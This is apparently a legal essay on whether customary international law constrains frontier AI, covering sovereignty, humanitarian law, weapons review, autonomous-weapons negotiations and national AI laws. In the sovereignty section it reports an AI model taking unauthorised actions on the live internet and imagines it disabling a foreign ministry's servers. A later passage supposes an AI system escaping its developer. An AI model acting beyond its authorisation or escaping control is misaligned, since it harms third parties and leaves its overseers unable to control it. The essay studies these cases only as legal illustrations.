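Under customary international law, no state may use coercion to interfere in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice called coercion the "very essence" of unlawful intervention. It also held that American interventions abroad had not changed the rule, because the United States had justified them on political grounds and had not claimed a new legal right to intervene.

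An intelligence agency that used AI agents to delete voters from a foreign electoral register would break this rule. According to ComplexDiscovery, election tampering is the example NATO members cite most often. Propaganda is a less clear case, because voters still make their own choice even if a thousand chatbots arguing for one candidate mislead them. Some lawyers argue that deception on a large enough scale takes away a real choice, but governments have not agreed on where persuasion becomes coercion.

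### Whether sovereignty is a rule in cyberspace

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its own territory, and settled custom protects it against physical intrusion. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping Albanian waters for mines without permission after British destroyers hit mines there.

States disagree about whether a remote intrusion that involves neither force nor coercion can breach sovereignty. ComplexDiscovery reports that most NATO members consider sovereignty a rule that a cyber operation can break. Britain, with some American support, treats it as a guiding principle from which other rules follow, so in its view an operation below the level of force and intervention does not breach sovereignty. A European Union statement lists sovereignty among "fundamental principles and rules", which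 does not by itself settle whether sovereignty is a rule or only a principle.

Even governments that recognise a rule of sovereignty do not apply it to every intrusion. Most NATO members would probably consider an operation a breach if it caused substantial harm, such as physical damage or injury, but not if its effects were negligible. New Zealand accepts territorial sovereignty as a rule but, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, would allow necessary defensive measures with minimally destructive effects. China gives sovereignty a much wider political meaning. A paper it issued in July 2026, as described by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, links digital sovereignty to each country's right to choose its own AI technologies.

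In a 2026 incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. If the model had permanently disabled a French ministry's servers, Britain would not have coerced France, and the damage might have been too slight to count as force. If sovereignty is a rule in cyberspace, Britain would probably have broken it through its own conduct, but if it is only a principle, France might have no claim.

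When an intrusion causes physical damage or stops equipment from working, the arguments for a customary rule prohibiting it are stronger than the arguments against. Most governments that have taken a position support such a rule, and *Corfu Channel* protects territory in the same way. The case for a rule is much weaker when an AI agent only copies files, because states routinely spy on each other and seldom call it a breach of international law.

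### Attacks in armed conflict

Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, limits how states fight, whether or not they were entitled to go to war. The principle of distinction allows an army to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The principle of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm.

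All three are customary law. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains their fullest text. The United States has not joined the Protocol but accepts that the basic rules bind it. In 1996 the Court called the fundamental rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible".

Suppose an army uses a frontier model to find enemy fighters in phone records and drone video. If the model marks a baker as a fighter because fighters often ring his shop, and the army kills him without better evidence, it has probably failed to take proper precautions. If he is at home with his family, the army must also weigh their lives against the military value of the strike. An officer who approves a recommendation every 20 seconds despite having time to check each one properly has not done everything feasible. The duty to take precautions may also require a commander to use AI, if the commander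 has a well-tested system that detects civilians more reliably than the staff.

These rules apply to military cyber operations too. In October 2024, an international conference that included all states affirmed that humanitarian law protects civilians against the risks of computer operations in armed conflict, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC applies this to operations that use AI, but it asks states whether existing law is enough for increasingly autonomous tools. Several NATO members say that governments still need to consider whether data counts as an object under the rules on attacks. If it does not, some of the rules that protect a pension office from bombing might not apply to the use of an AI agent to erase a country's pension records.

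### Knowingly helping another state break the law

Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility makes a state responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrong that would also be unlawful for the helper. The International Court of Justice recognised this rule as custom in the Srebrenica case. A government might, for example, supply an ally with an AI targeting system and keep updating it after learning that the ally uses it to target crowded markets. The updates could make the supplier responsible for its help, and the ally would remain responsible for the attacks.

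Lawyers disagree about what the helping state must have known or intended. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the International Law Commission's commentary adds that the state must give the help with a view to facilitating the wrong. On that reading, a supplier that knew of the attacks but only wanted to keep its ally's friendship might escape responsibility. The help must also contribute to the wrong, so supplying a language model that the ally's army uses only for payroll would not qualify. If a private company makes the sale, the export licence is still the state's act, and a government that grants one with full knowledge of the attacks takes a legal risk.

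### Biological and chemical weapons

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, and that ban now binds every state as customary international law. If a military laboratory used an AI model to design a deadlier virus or nerve gas and the army released it in war, the state would break the ban regardless of AI's role in the design.

The more common fear is that a company's frontier AI model might help a private group make a biological weapon. Three sources of law are relevant to this risk, but only one is customary international law.

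| Source | States bound | Main duties on biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | All | Do not use them. A ban on making or keeping them is likely, but harder to prove separately. |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Its parties, which are nearly all states, including the United States and China but not Israel | Do not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer them. Prohibit and prevent these activities at home. |
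| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | All UN members | Do not support private groups that seek them. Enforce laws against making, acquiring or using them, and against helping others to do so. Control related materials. |

The customary ban concerns a state's own use, so it has little bearing on a model that helps a private group. A victim state would have to rely on the general duty of prevention, which may not cover harm that somebody causes deliberately. It is also hard to show that custom bans making and keeping these weapons, because almost every state has joined the Convention and may only be complying with it.

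Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. A government that knowingly let a domestic model guide a group through the production of anthrax would have great difficulty defending itself. But Article IV leaves the choice of measures to each party, and the governments that wrote it were thinking of germs and laboratories. It does not specify which models to test, and the Convention has no inspectorate.

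Resolution 1540 binds states because Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so its force comes from a treaty, even though it applies to practically every country. Under the resolution, a government must be able to punish someone who uses a model to help terrorists make a weapon. It is less certain whether the government must also control the model, because the resolution's definition of "related materials" includes technology only if treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists cover it. A general-purpose model may fall outside all of these, even if it contains a great deal of biological knowledge.

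The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states, is the inspectorate for chemical weapons. But the organisation cannot compel an AI company to submit its model tests for outside review, as Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*.

### Whether states must review new weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. China joined the Protocol in 1983, so it has this duty by treaty. The United States is not a party, so whether it has the duty depends on customary international law.

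Some evidence supports a customary duty of weapons review. The American military has reviewed its new weapons since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. The ICRC also argues that every state must ensure respect for humanitarian law and can hardly do so without checking its weapons. But only a minority of the Protocol's parties are known to carry out reviews, and the United States presents its own as policy. None of the 161 rules in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary humanitarian law requires a review.

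A customary duty to hold a formal review, with lawyers and a written opinion, is therefore unproven. Every state must still avoid using weapons that cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so it has to know enough about a weapon to judge whether it can make that distinction. An army would find it hard to justify using an untested AI targeting system in a city, whether or not custom requires a formal review.

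Frontier AI makes such reviews difficult to organise. A software update can change how a system picks targets, so an earlier approval may no longer be valid. It is also unclear when a general-purpose model becomes part of a weapon. A model that translates captured documents probably does not need a review under Article 36, but it probably does once an army connects it to drones and lets it choose their targets.

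### What the Martens clause adds

The Martens clause, which dates from 1899, provides in its modern form that where treaties are silent, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that the clause is itself customary law and called it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology.

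In October 2026 Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, applied the Martens clause to AI in weapons. In an interview reported in Kommersant's *Замгенсека ООН призвал к ответственности при применении ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), he said that the principles of humanity and public conscience should govern whatever existing law does not cover.

Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause can do. On a modest reading, it only prevents a state from arguing that a weapon is lawful because no treaty mentions it. A state could not use that argument to defend an AI system that targets civilians, but the clause would add little there because custom already bans attacks on civilians. On a more ambitious reading, which Judge Shahabuddeen supported in his 1996 dissent on nuclear weapons, humanity and public conscience can have legal force of their own. Critics of autonomous weapons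 could then argue that letting a machine decide to kill offends public conscience and is unlawful even if the machine never makes a mistake.

The modest reading fits the Court's opinion better. The Court used the clause to confirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons but did not derive a ban from it. It could not decide whether using them would always be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. If the clause did not settle the matter for weapons that can destroy cities, it is unlikely to ban an accurate autonomous drone. There is also no agreed way to measure public conscience.

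### Whether a human must decide on each attack

No customary rule requires a person to approve each attack. Armies and navies have long used weapons that act without such approval. A sea mine explodes when a ship sets it off, perhaps weeks after a crew laid it, and some warships have guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Treaties restrict some of these weapons, but states have not generally treated them as unlawful just because nobody approves each attack.

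A more promising argument starts from existing humanitarian law. Deciding whether civilian deaths would be excessive takes judgment, and the law expects people to exercise it. A commander who releases an autonomous system without knowing where it will go or whom it may hit cannot make that decision. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC regard human control and judgment as implicit requirements of humanitarian law, while the United States sees them only as useful means of complying with it. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye has denied that references to human control and judgment create a new legal standard.

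Even if Austria is right, a human does not have to decide on every attack. Most governments in the talks on autonomous weapons accept that the necessary degree of control depends on the context. A commander might lawfully set a system to destroy missiles over an empty stretch of sea for an hour, but have to confirm each target in a town, because nobody could judge in advance who would be there.

A stricter rule would probably require new law. The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. In November 2026, governments gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and left its legal form open (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

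### Why these rules say little about training and testing

Nearly all of these rules apply when a state acts against someone else, such as by bombing a town or rigging an election. Training a model in a data centre at home is not such an act, even if the model could later help with one. In 1996, the International Court of Justice said that whether merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat depends on whether the use of force the state has in mind would be lawful. It also found that weapons are unlawful when a rule prohibits them, not merely because no rule permits them. In *Nicaragua*, the Court had held that no rule limits a state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted it, by treaty or otherwise.

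A customary ban on using AI to attack civilians does not imply a ban on training a model that could do it. Similarly, the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their manufacture, and several countries lawfully kept large stockpiles for decades. Governments negotiated separate treaties in 1972 and 1993 to ban making and keeping the weapons.

Some governments want to keep the gap. The UN expert group's final report on autonomous weapons, adopted in September 2026, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer refers to design and development, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it.

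A few rules apply before a state uses an AI system. Article 36 covers the study and development of weapons by states that have joined the Protocol, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons as well as their use. The duty to take precautions gives an army a strong reason to test a targeting system before a war, because a commander cannot sensibly rely on a tool whose error rate nobody has measured. If a government's test sends an AI agent into another country's network, the test may violate that country's sovereignty.

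These rules provide almost no guidance for a private company that trains a civilian model. They also fit loss of control poorly, because they mostly assume that a state is using the system. If an AI system escapes from its developer and no government directs it, an injured state would have to rely on the duty of prevention and ask what the host government did to stop it.

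## What agreement by consensus proves about the law

No government objected when the UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its final report in September 2026. Whether such a text proves that every state accepts its contents as law depends on how the governments reached agreement and on the words they agreed to.

### Consensus, unanimity and general practice

Consensus is a procedure in which the chair of a meeting puts forward a text, asks whether anyone objects, and declares it adopted without a vote if nobody does. A government that dislikes the text may let it pass because it got something in return, does not want to stand alone, or thinks the text is harmless. Unanimity is more demanding, since every state has to vote in favour.

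Custom requires general practice, which is what states do over time rather than what they decide, and it does not have to be universal. If all 193 UN members adopted by consensus a declaration that AI developers need a licence, but none then licensed any developers, there would be no customary rule. States can also create custom through their conduct without adopting a text at any meeting.

The difference matters most when one state holds out. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Any one of them can therefore block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports, but no single state can stop a customary rule from forming.

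A state that objects alone to an emerging rule can at most win an exemption for itself as a persistent objector, although many objectors together can stop the rule from forming. The International Law Commission gives the example of the territorial sea, the belt of water next to the coast that belongs to the coastal state. Some states wanted a limit of three, four or six miles and opposed the emerging rule that allowed up to 12. The United States and Britain kept their own belts at three miles until the late 1980s, but the 12-mile limit still became the general rule.

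Russia can keep a sentence about human control out of a CCW text, but the same requirement could still become customary law, even if Russia alone objected, if other states followed it and accepted it as law.

### When a UN resolution is evidence of law

Under Conclusion 12 of the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, a resolution of an international organisation or conference cannot create a customary rule by itself. It may be evidence that a rule exists, or help one to develop, but a provision in it reflects custom only if it corresponds to a general practice accepted as law. The Commission gives special attention to the UN General Assembly because nearly every state is a member. It also warns that governments often vote for political reasons, and that their lawyers check resolutions less carefully than treaties.

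A lawyer who wants to know what a resolution proves has to look at several things:

- The wording. A statement that international law requires something is a better sign than a wish, and the choice or avoidance of particular terms may be significant, in the preamble as well as in the main text.
- The support. The Commission considers resolutions with negative votes or abstentions unlikely to reflect custom.
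- The explanations that governments give just before or after adoption, and any statement that a government dissociates itself from a consensus.
- The practice outside the meeting. If it is absent, different or inconsistent, the provision is no evidence of a rule.

The International Court of Justice applied a test of this kind in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Since 1961, the General Assembly had regularly adopted resolutions declaring the use of these weapons illegal. Some governments told the Court that this long series of resolutions proved a customary ban. Others replied that the resolutions were not binding and that many states, including nuclear powers, had not supported them.

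The International Court of Justice accepted that a General Assembly resolution can be evidence that states accept a rule as law, and that a series of resolutions may show this acceptance developing gradually. But it found that the Assembly's resolutions on nuclear weapons did not establish such acceptance. Several had passed with many negative votes and abstentions, and some declared only that the use of nuclear weapons "should be prohibited". States' continued reliance on nuclear deterrence also counted against a customary ban.

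In the 1961 resolution, the Assembly had reviewed older agreements, described the effects of nuclear weapons and then applied the general rules of war to those weapons. The Court also reasoned that if a specific ban had existed, the Assembly could simply have referred to it.

Supporters of a ban argued that votes against the Assembly's resolutions could not undo rules that were already binding, because the resolutions merely applied existing humanitarian law to a new weapon. This argument did not secure a specific ban, but it is sound for the general rules, which the Court applied regardless of the nuclear powers' views on the resolutions.

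### The General Assembly's resolutions on AI

The Assembly adopted its main resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. The United States led the drafting of one on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and China led another on helping developing countries build AI capacity that July. In August 2025 the Assembly set up the UN's scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue. It is unusual for the two host states each to lead a text that the other accepts. But these resolutions are recommendations about policy and cooperation, so the lack of opposition mostly shows that governments share their aims.

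Military AI has led to votes, and the wording is more revealing there.

| Resolution | What the Assembly does in it | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | "Stress" the urgent need to address concerns; "request" a report | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Arrange informal consultations | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | "Calls upon" CCW parties to work towards completing a draft | 164 | 6 | 7 |
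| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | "Demanded" human control and oversight | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) has four operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly acts. In them, the Assembly "underlines" the need for an inclusive approach, "encourages" further exchanges, "stresses" an urgent need, "calls upon" the CCW parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", and "decides" to put the subject on its next agenda. None of these paragraphs sets rules for what an army may do with a weapon.

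The resolution states the law in its preamble, where the Assembly affirms that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons, and reaffirms that any weapon that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law "must not be used". This is good evidence that the 164 states in favour think the older law covers autonomous weapons, but it does not show that they recognise a separate rule on autonomy. As in 1961, the Assembly applied a general rule to a new kind of weapon. If a specific ban already existed, this would have been a roundabout way to refer to it.

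Even a large majority leaves some states unaccounted for. The UN General Assembly counted 177 members taking part in that vote, so 16 expressed no view.

The resolution on nuclear command systems uses the strongest verb, "demand", but has the weakest support. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of them are among the nine countries known or believed to have nuclear weapons. The Assembly can also demand conduct merely because it is wise, so a demand does not imply that the law already requires that conduct.

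France, Britain and the United States publicly committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they later voted against the resolution. Governments can act as a proposed rule would require without accepting it as law. On this evidence, a customary duty of human control over nuclear command remains unproven.

Sponsors can also weaken a text to gain votes. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons contained no mandate for treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed one. The Assembly decides by majority, so those states could not have blocked the resolution. The sponsors evidently left the mandate out to win more votes, and the resolution received 166.

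One clear advantage of votes as evidence is that they identify the dissenters. In 2023, the Assembly's disarmament committee took 11 separate votes on provisions of the autonomous weapons resolution before approving the whole by 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United Nations lists India and Russia among the opponents, and China and Israel among those abstaining. Separate votes show which provisions a government disputed, whereas a lawyer has to look for that information in speeches if a text passes by consensus.

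### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue first met in July 2026. According to the United Nations, its purpose is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to facilitate open discussions. None of these tasks includes stating or making law.

The meeting's main product was a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs "observed four areas of emerging convergence": the promise and wider implications of AI, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

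Some of the wording is stronger, such as the statement under the third heading that respect for human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". But the co-chairs were describing what they had heard, and "emerging" implies that agreement was incomplete. According to the Global Network Initiative, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, spoke of three phases: preparation, the Dialogue itself, and the summary with follow-up. None of these phases resembles governments adopting a text. A government that disagreed with the summary could not vote against it or block consensus, so its silence is not evidence of acceptance.

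Individual governments' statements in Geneva are more useful. If a minister declared there that international law obliges states to supervise AI developers, a lawyer could cite the speech as evidence of that government's view. The next Dialogue is due to meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and governments that want to establish a duty could assert it there in legal terms.

### How consensus shaped the autonomous weapons report

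The talks on autonomous weapons are a better test, because governments bargained over exact wording for years. The expert group's 2023 mandate was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 2025). Governments could therefore work on the rules without first agreeing whether they would be binding.

By December 2025 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts had a long draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025). The *Rolling Text* describes the agreement as provisional and says that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A lawyer cannot treat one paragraph of it as agreed, because a government may have accepted that paragraph only in the hope of winning another.

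The draft of July 2026 still required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. ICRC (2026) linked these requirements to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

The final version no longer contained those four terms. Human Rights Watch, which blames Russia and the United States among others, reports that the group also dropped its reference to ethical considerations and narrowed the scope from international law in general to humanitarian law alone. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so its judgment that the report was "significantly watered down" is partisan, but the deletions are a matter of record.

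The narrower scope is the clearest effect of the consensus rule. Nine months earlier, 164 states in the General Assembly had voted for a text that applied human rights law to autonomous weapons. That law matters for police forces, which do not normally operate under humanitarian law. The Assembly could keep the reference to human rights law despite opposition, but the expert group could adopt a text only if no state objected.

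Shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate said the country was joining consensus on a "technical reference", according to a United Nations transcript. The delegate said that sentences with "must" reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only as far as that state was already bound. Türkiye has not joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, so it did not want its agreement to suggest that it accepted these sentences as settled custom, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

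After that statement, nobody can fairly cite the report as proof that Türkiye accepts its contents as customary law. The statement does not undo other governments' acceptance, but a lawyer would have to check whether they made similar statements.

Statements for the record can also make a text more precise. At the same meeting, the chair explained that the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon to depend on what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. This explanation would weaken an army's later argument that its drone fell outside the description because it was designed for surveillance.

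The group's chair later told the committee preparing the next conference that the adoption took place on Friday 4 September. Human Rights Watch says the session ended in the early hours of Saturday. On the last day the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for finishing late without formally missing a deadline. Negotiators who are short of time have a strong incentive to delete text that is still disputed.

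### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW parties met for their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. According to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while Israel, Russia and the United States were opposed.

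The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran until nearly 4:45 the next morning. Some formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and diplomats spent hours overnight on a few words, at one point huddling around Russia's representative. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, described a balance in which some countries had the power and others had the majority.

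The parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, and left the expert group to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed", A News reported. Governments with opposite aims could accept the same sentence because it committed them to elaborating an instrument, not to negotiating a treaty.

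The decision proves that the parties agreed to keep working. It neither establishes a rule about autonomous weapons nor counts as evidence against the older rules. Russia and the United States have long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, so they are not denying that it binds them when they resist a new treaty.

Support for negotiations looks quite different depending on who counted it and how.

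- In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).
- A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties with a vote.
- In October 2026, 163 states voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution that, in the ICRC's description, called for negotiating an instrument.

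Some governments may have changed their minds over that year, but a state could also vote for the October resolution without wanting a treaty, because "an instrument" can be non-binding. The figure of 163 therefore doesn't show how many states would accept binding rules, let alone how many think they are already bound.

Frustrated governments could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, warned in March that some countries might do this, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Opponents could not block the text of such a treaty, but they could decline to join it.

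### Stronger evidence, or weaker

There is a good argument that a text adopted by consensus is better evidence of customary law than one adopted by majority. In 1996, the General Assembly's resolutions on nuclear weapons failed as proof partly because so many states had not supported them. The expert group's report does not have that weakness. Russia and the United States plainly read it closely, and both allowed its adoption when either could have blocked it. A government that can veto a description of its own legal duties has every reason and opportunity to object, so its silence would seem to count as acceptance.

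The opposing argument is that governments reach consensus by compromising on the wording. Rain Liivoja, a director of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, described the November decision as one that nobody wanted but everyone could grudgingly live with. In the UN cyber reports, there was consensus on due diligence only as a voluntary norm. A government also has less reason to fight a sentence if it believes the whole document is non-binding, so its failure to object may be only weak evidence that it accepts the sentence as law.

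This second argument is stronger for most texts on AI, but it does not apply equally to every sentence in them. A plain statement of existing law that survived hard bargaining is valuable evidence, because the governments most likely to object had the chance to delete it. One example is the statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. It supports the view that some human judgment is legally necessary, although Türkiye's reservation weakens it and governments still disagree about how much control is enough. Wording that each side can interpret in its own way proves little more than that governments wanted to agree.

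Because the word "predictability" was removed, the report cannot help to prove that the law requires it. The removal does not show that governments consider unpredictable weapons lawful, since one or two states may have insisted on it for tactical reasons. The ICRC can still derive a predictability requirement from the older ban on indiscriminate attacks.

The same care would be needed if the Assembly turned to the most capable civilian models. If it adopted a resolution without a vote that "encourages" states to test frontier AI before release, states would not have accepted a legal duty by failing to object. If governments then began to require tests, the resolution might be the start of a practice.

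A second resolution could affirm that international law already obliges states to prevent serious physical harm abroad from AI. If the Assembly adopted it by 140 votes to 8, with the United States and China against, it would be much better evidence of what 140 governments believe the law to be. The opposition of the two main host states would be a serious weakness if the duty were new, but a much smaller one if the resolution only applied the old duty of prevention to AI.

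## Whether states' conduct has created a customary rule specific to frontier AI

Governments have also acted on AI outside UN negotiations, through national laws, testing programmes, summit pledges and talks between the United States and China. If enough of them acted alike because they believed the law required it, their conduct could have created a customary rule specific to frontier AI, separate from the older duty of prevention.

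States' conduct gives the most support to three possible rules. The first would require states to make developers publish a safety framework, a document explaining how a company finds and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The second would require states to make developers report serious incidents. The third would apply only to states with nuclear weapons and would require them to keep people in control of any decision to use those weapons.

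### Laws that bind developers

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from a security policy centre in Geneva, surveys national practice and finds that governments with very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that people can't control. The article supports the compact proposed by the Strategic Foresight Group, and it interprets national practice broadly. Two of its examples, from the Emirati company G42 and the Shanghai AI Lab, are frameworks that the developers wrote for their own models. Both developers have close ties to their governments, but a lawyer would need proof that a government ordered the frameworks before citing them as state practice.

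Legislation is better evidence. The main laws are these:

| Who acted | Main duties on developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
| China | Assess the security of certain public generative AI services and register their algorithms | August 2023 |
| South Korea | Identify and reduce risks from systems above a computing threshold, prepare for incidents | January 2026 |
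| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents | January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Undergo independent audits every year | 2027, with audits from 2028 |

No government appears to have said that international law required it to pass any of these laws. The EU relied mainly on its power to regulate its internal market, and China based its 2023 measures on its own cybersecurity and data statutes. These are domestic reasons, so they are not evidence of acceptance as law.

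The EU law applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones, but it would largely not cover a French developer that sold its model only in Brazil. This also suggests that the law was not designed to protect other countries from developers in the EU. A law meant to do that would focus on developers based in the EU, wherever they sold their models. California's law comes closer to that aim, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not depend on where the victims live.

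Although the EU is not a state, the International Law Commission accepts that an organisation's conduct can count towards a customary rule where its members have transferred powers to it. The EU's regulation applies directly in 27 countries, but they belong to one region and acted through one decision, so they cannot be counted as 27 independent examples.

China's practice is limited evidence of a customary rule. GCSP reports that China has a special tier for advanced systems and calls for rapid reporting of serious incidents. The tier comes from a non-binding framework by TC260, a national standards committee. The 2023 measures are binding, but they cover services for the public, so they don't apply to a developer that only tests a model internally.

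### Whether California's law is American practice

Three of the six laws come from American states. Under the law of international responsibility, a California statute counts as conduct of the United States, just as an act of Congress does. These laws also reach most of the American industry, since the leading developers have offices in California or do business there and in New York. The Illinois law is the first from an American state to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

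State laws such as California's SB 53 are weak evidence of what the United States accepts as law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the International Law Commission, a country's practice may be given less weight when it varies, and here the federal and state governments openly disagree. Only the federal government speaks for the country on international law, so even if California declared that SB 53 fulfils a duty to other nations, that would be little evidence of the American position.

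Congress could change this with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The bill would use a computing threshold to define the most powerful systems, but it is still a discussion draft.

### Tests and pledges that companies may refuse

By early 2025 Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Testing of a model by officials at such an institute is state practice, and more substantial than a speech. But the institutes depend largely on companies' consent. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US Commerce Department's testing centre early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with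 White House*. President Trump's executive order the next month made early access a general but voluntary framework, and GCSP notes that it pointedly rejected mandatory licensing. A government would be unlikely to let developers refuse testing if it believed it owed other countries a duty to test.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence follows the same approach. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence'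 accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A president's signature is an official act, so the Accord counts as American practice of some kind, but it shows a government encouraging companies to behave well. Trump called it "morally binding", and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), treats it as a turn towards corporate "self-policing". The signatories wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by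 Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They would not have written this if they thought the law already required the steps. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will be keeping their own promise, which is not state practice.

The AI summits also produced pledges. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, and the 2026 New Delhi declaration, like the earlier ones, was not binding. Scholefield and colleagues observe that many international efforts of this period rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

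The Seoul promise is still relevant because California turned much the same commitment into law the following year. A customary rule can begin as a voluntary practice that some governments then make compulsory. But governments have not yet taken the next step of telling each other that the practice is required under international law.

### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The two main host states, the United States and China, have made a few statements together. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024. Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*,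 2024). A "need" may be legal or merely practical, and neither leader mentioned a legal duty.

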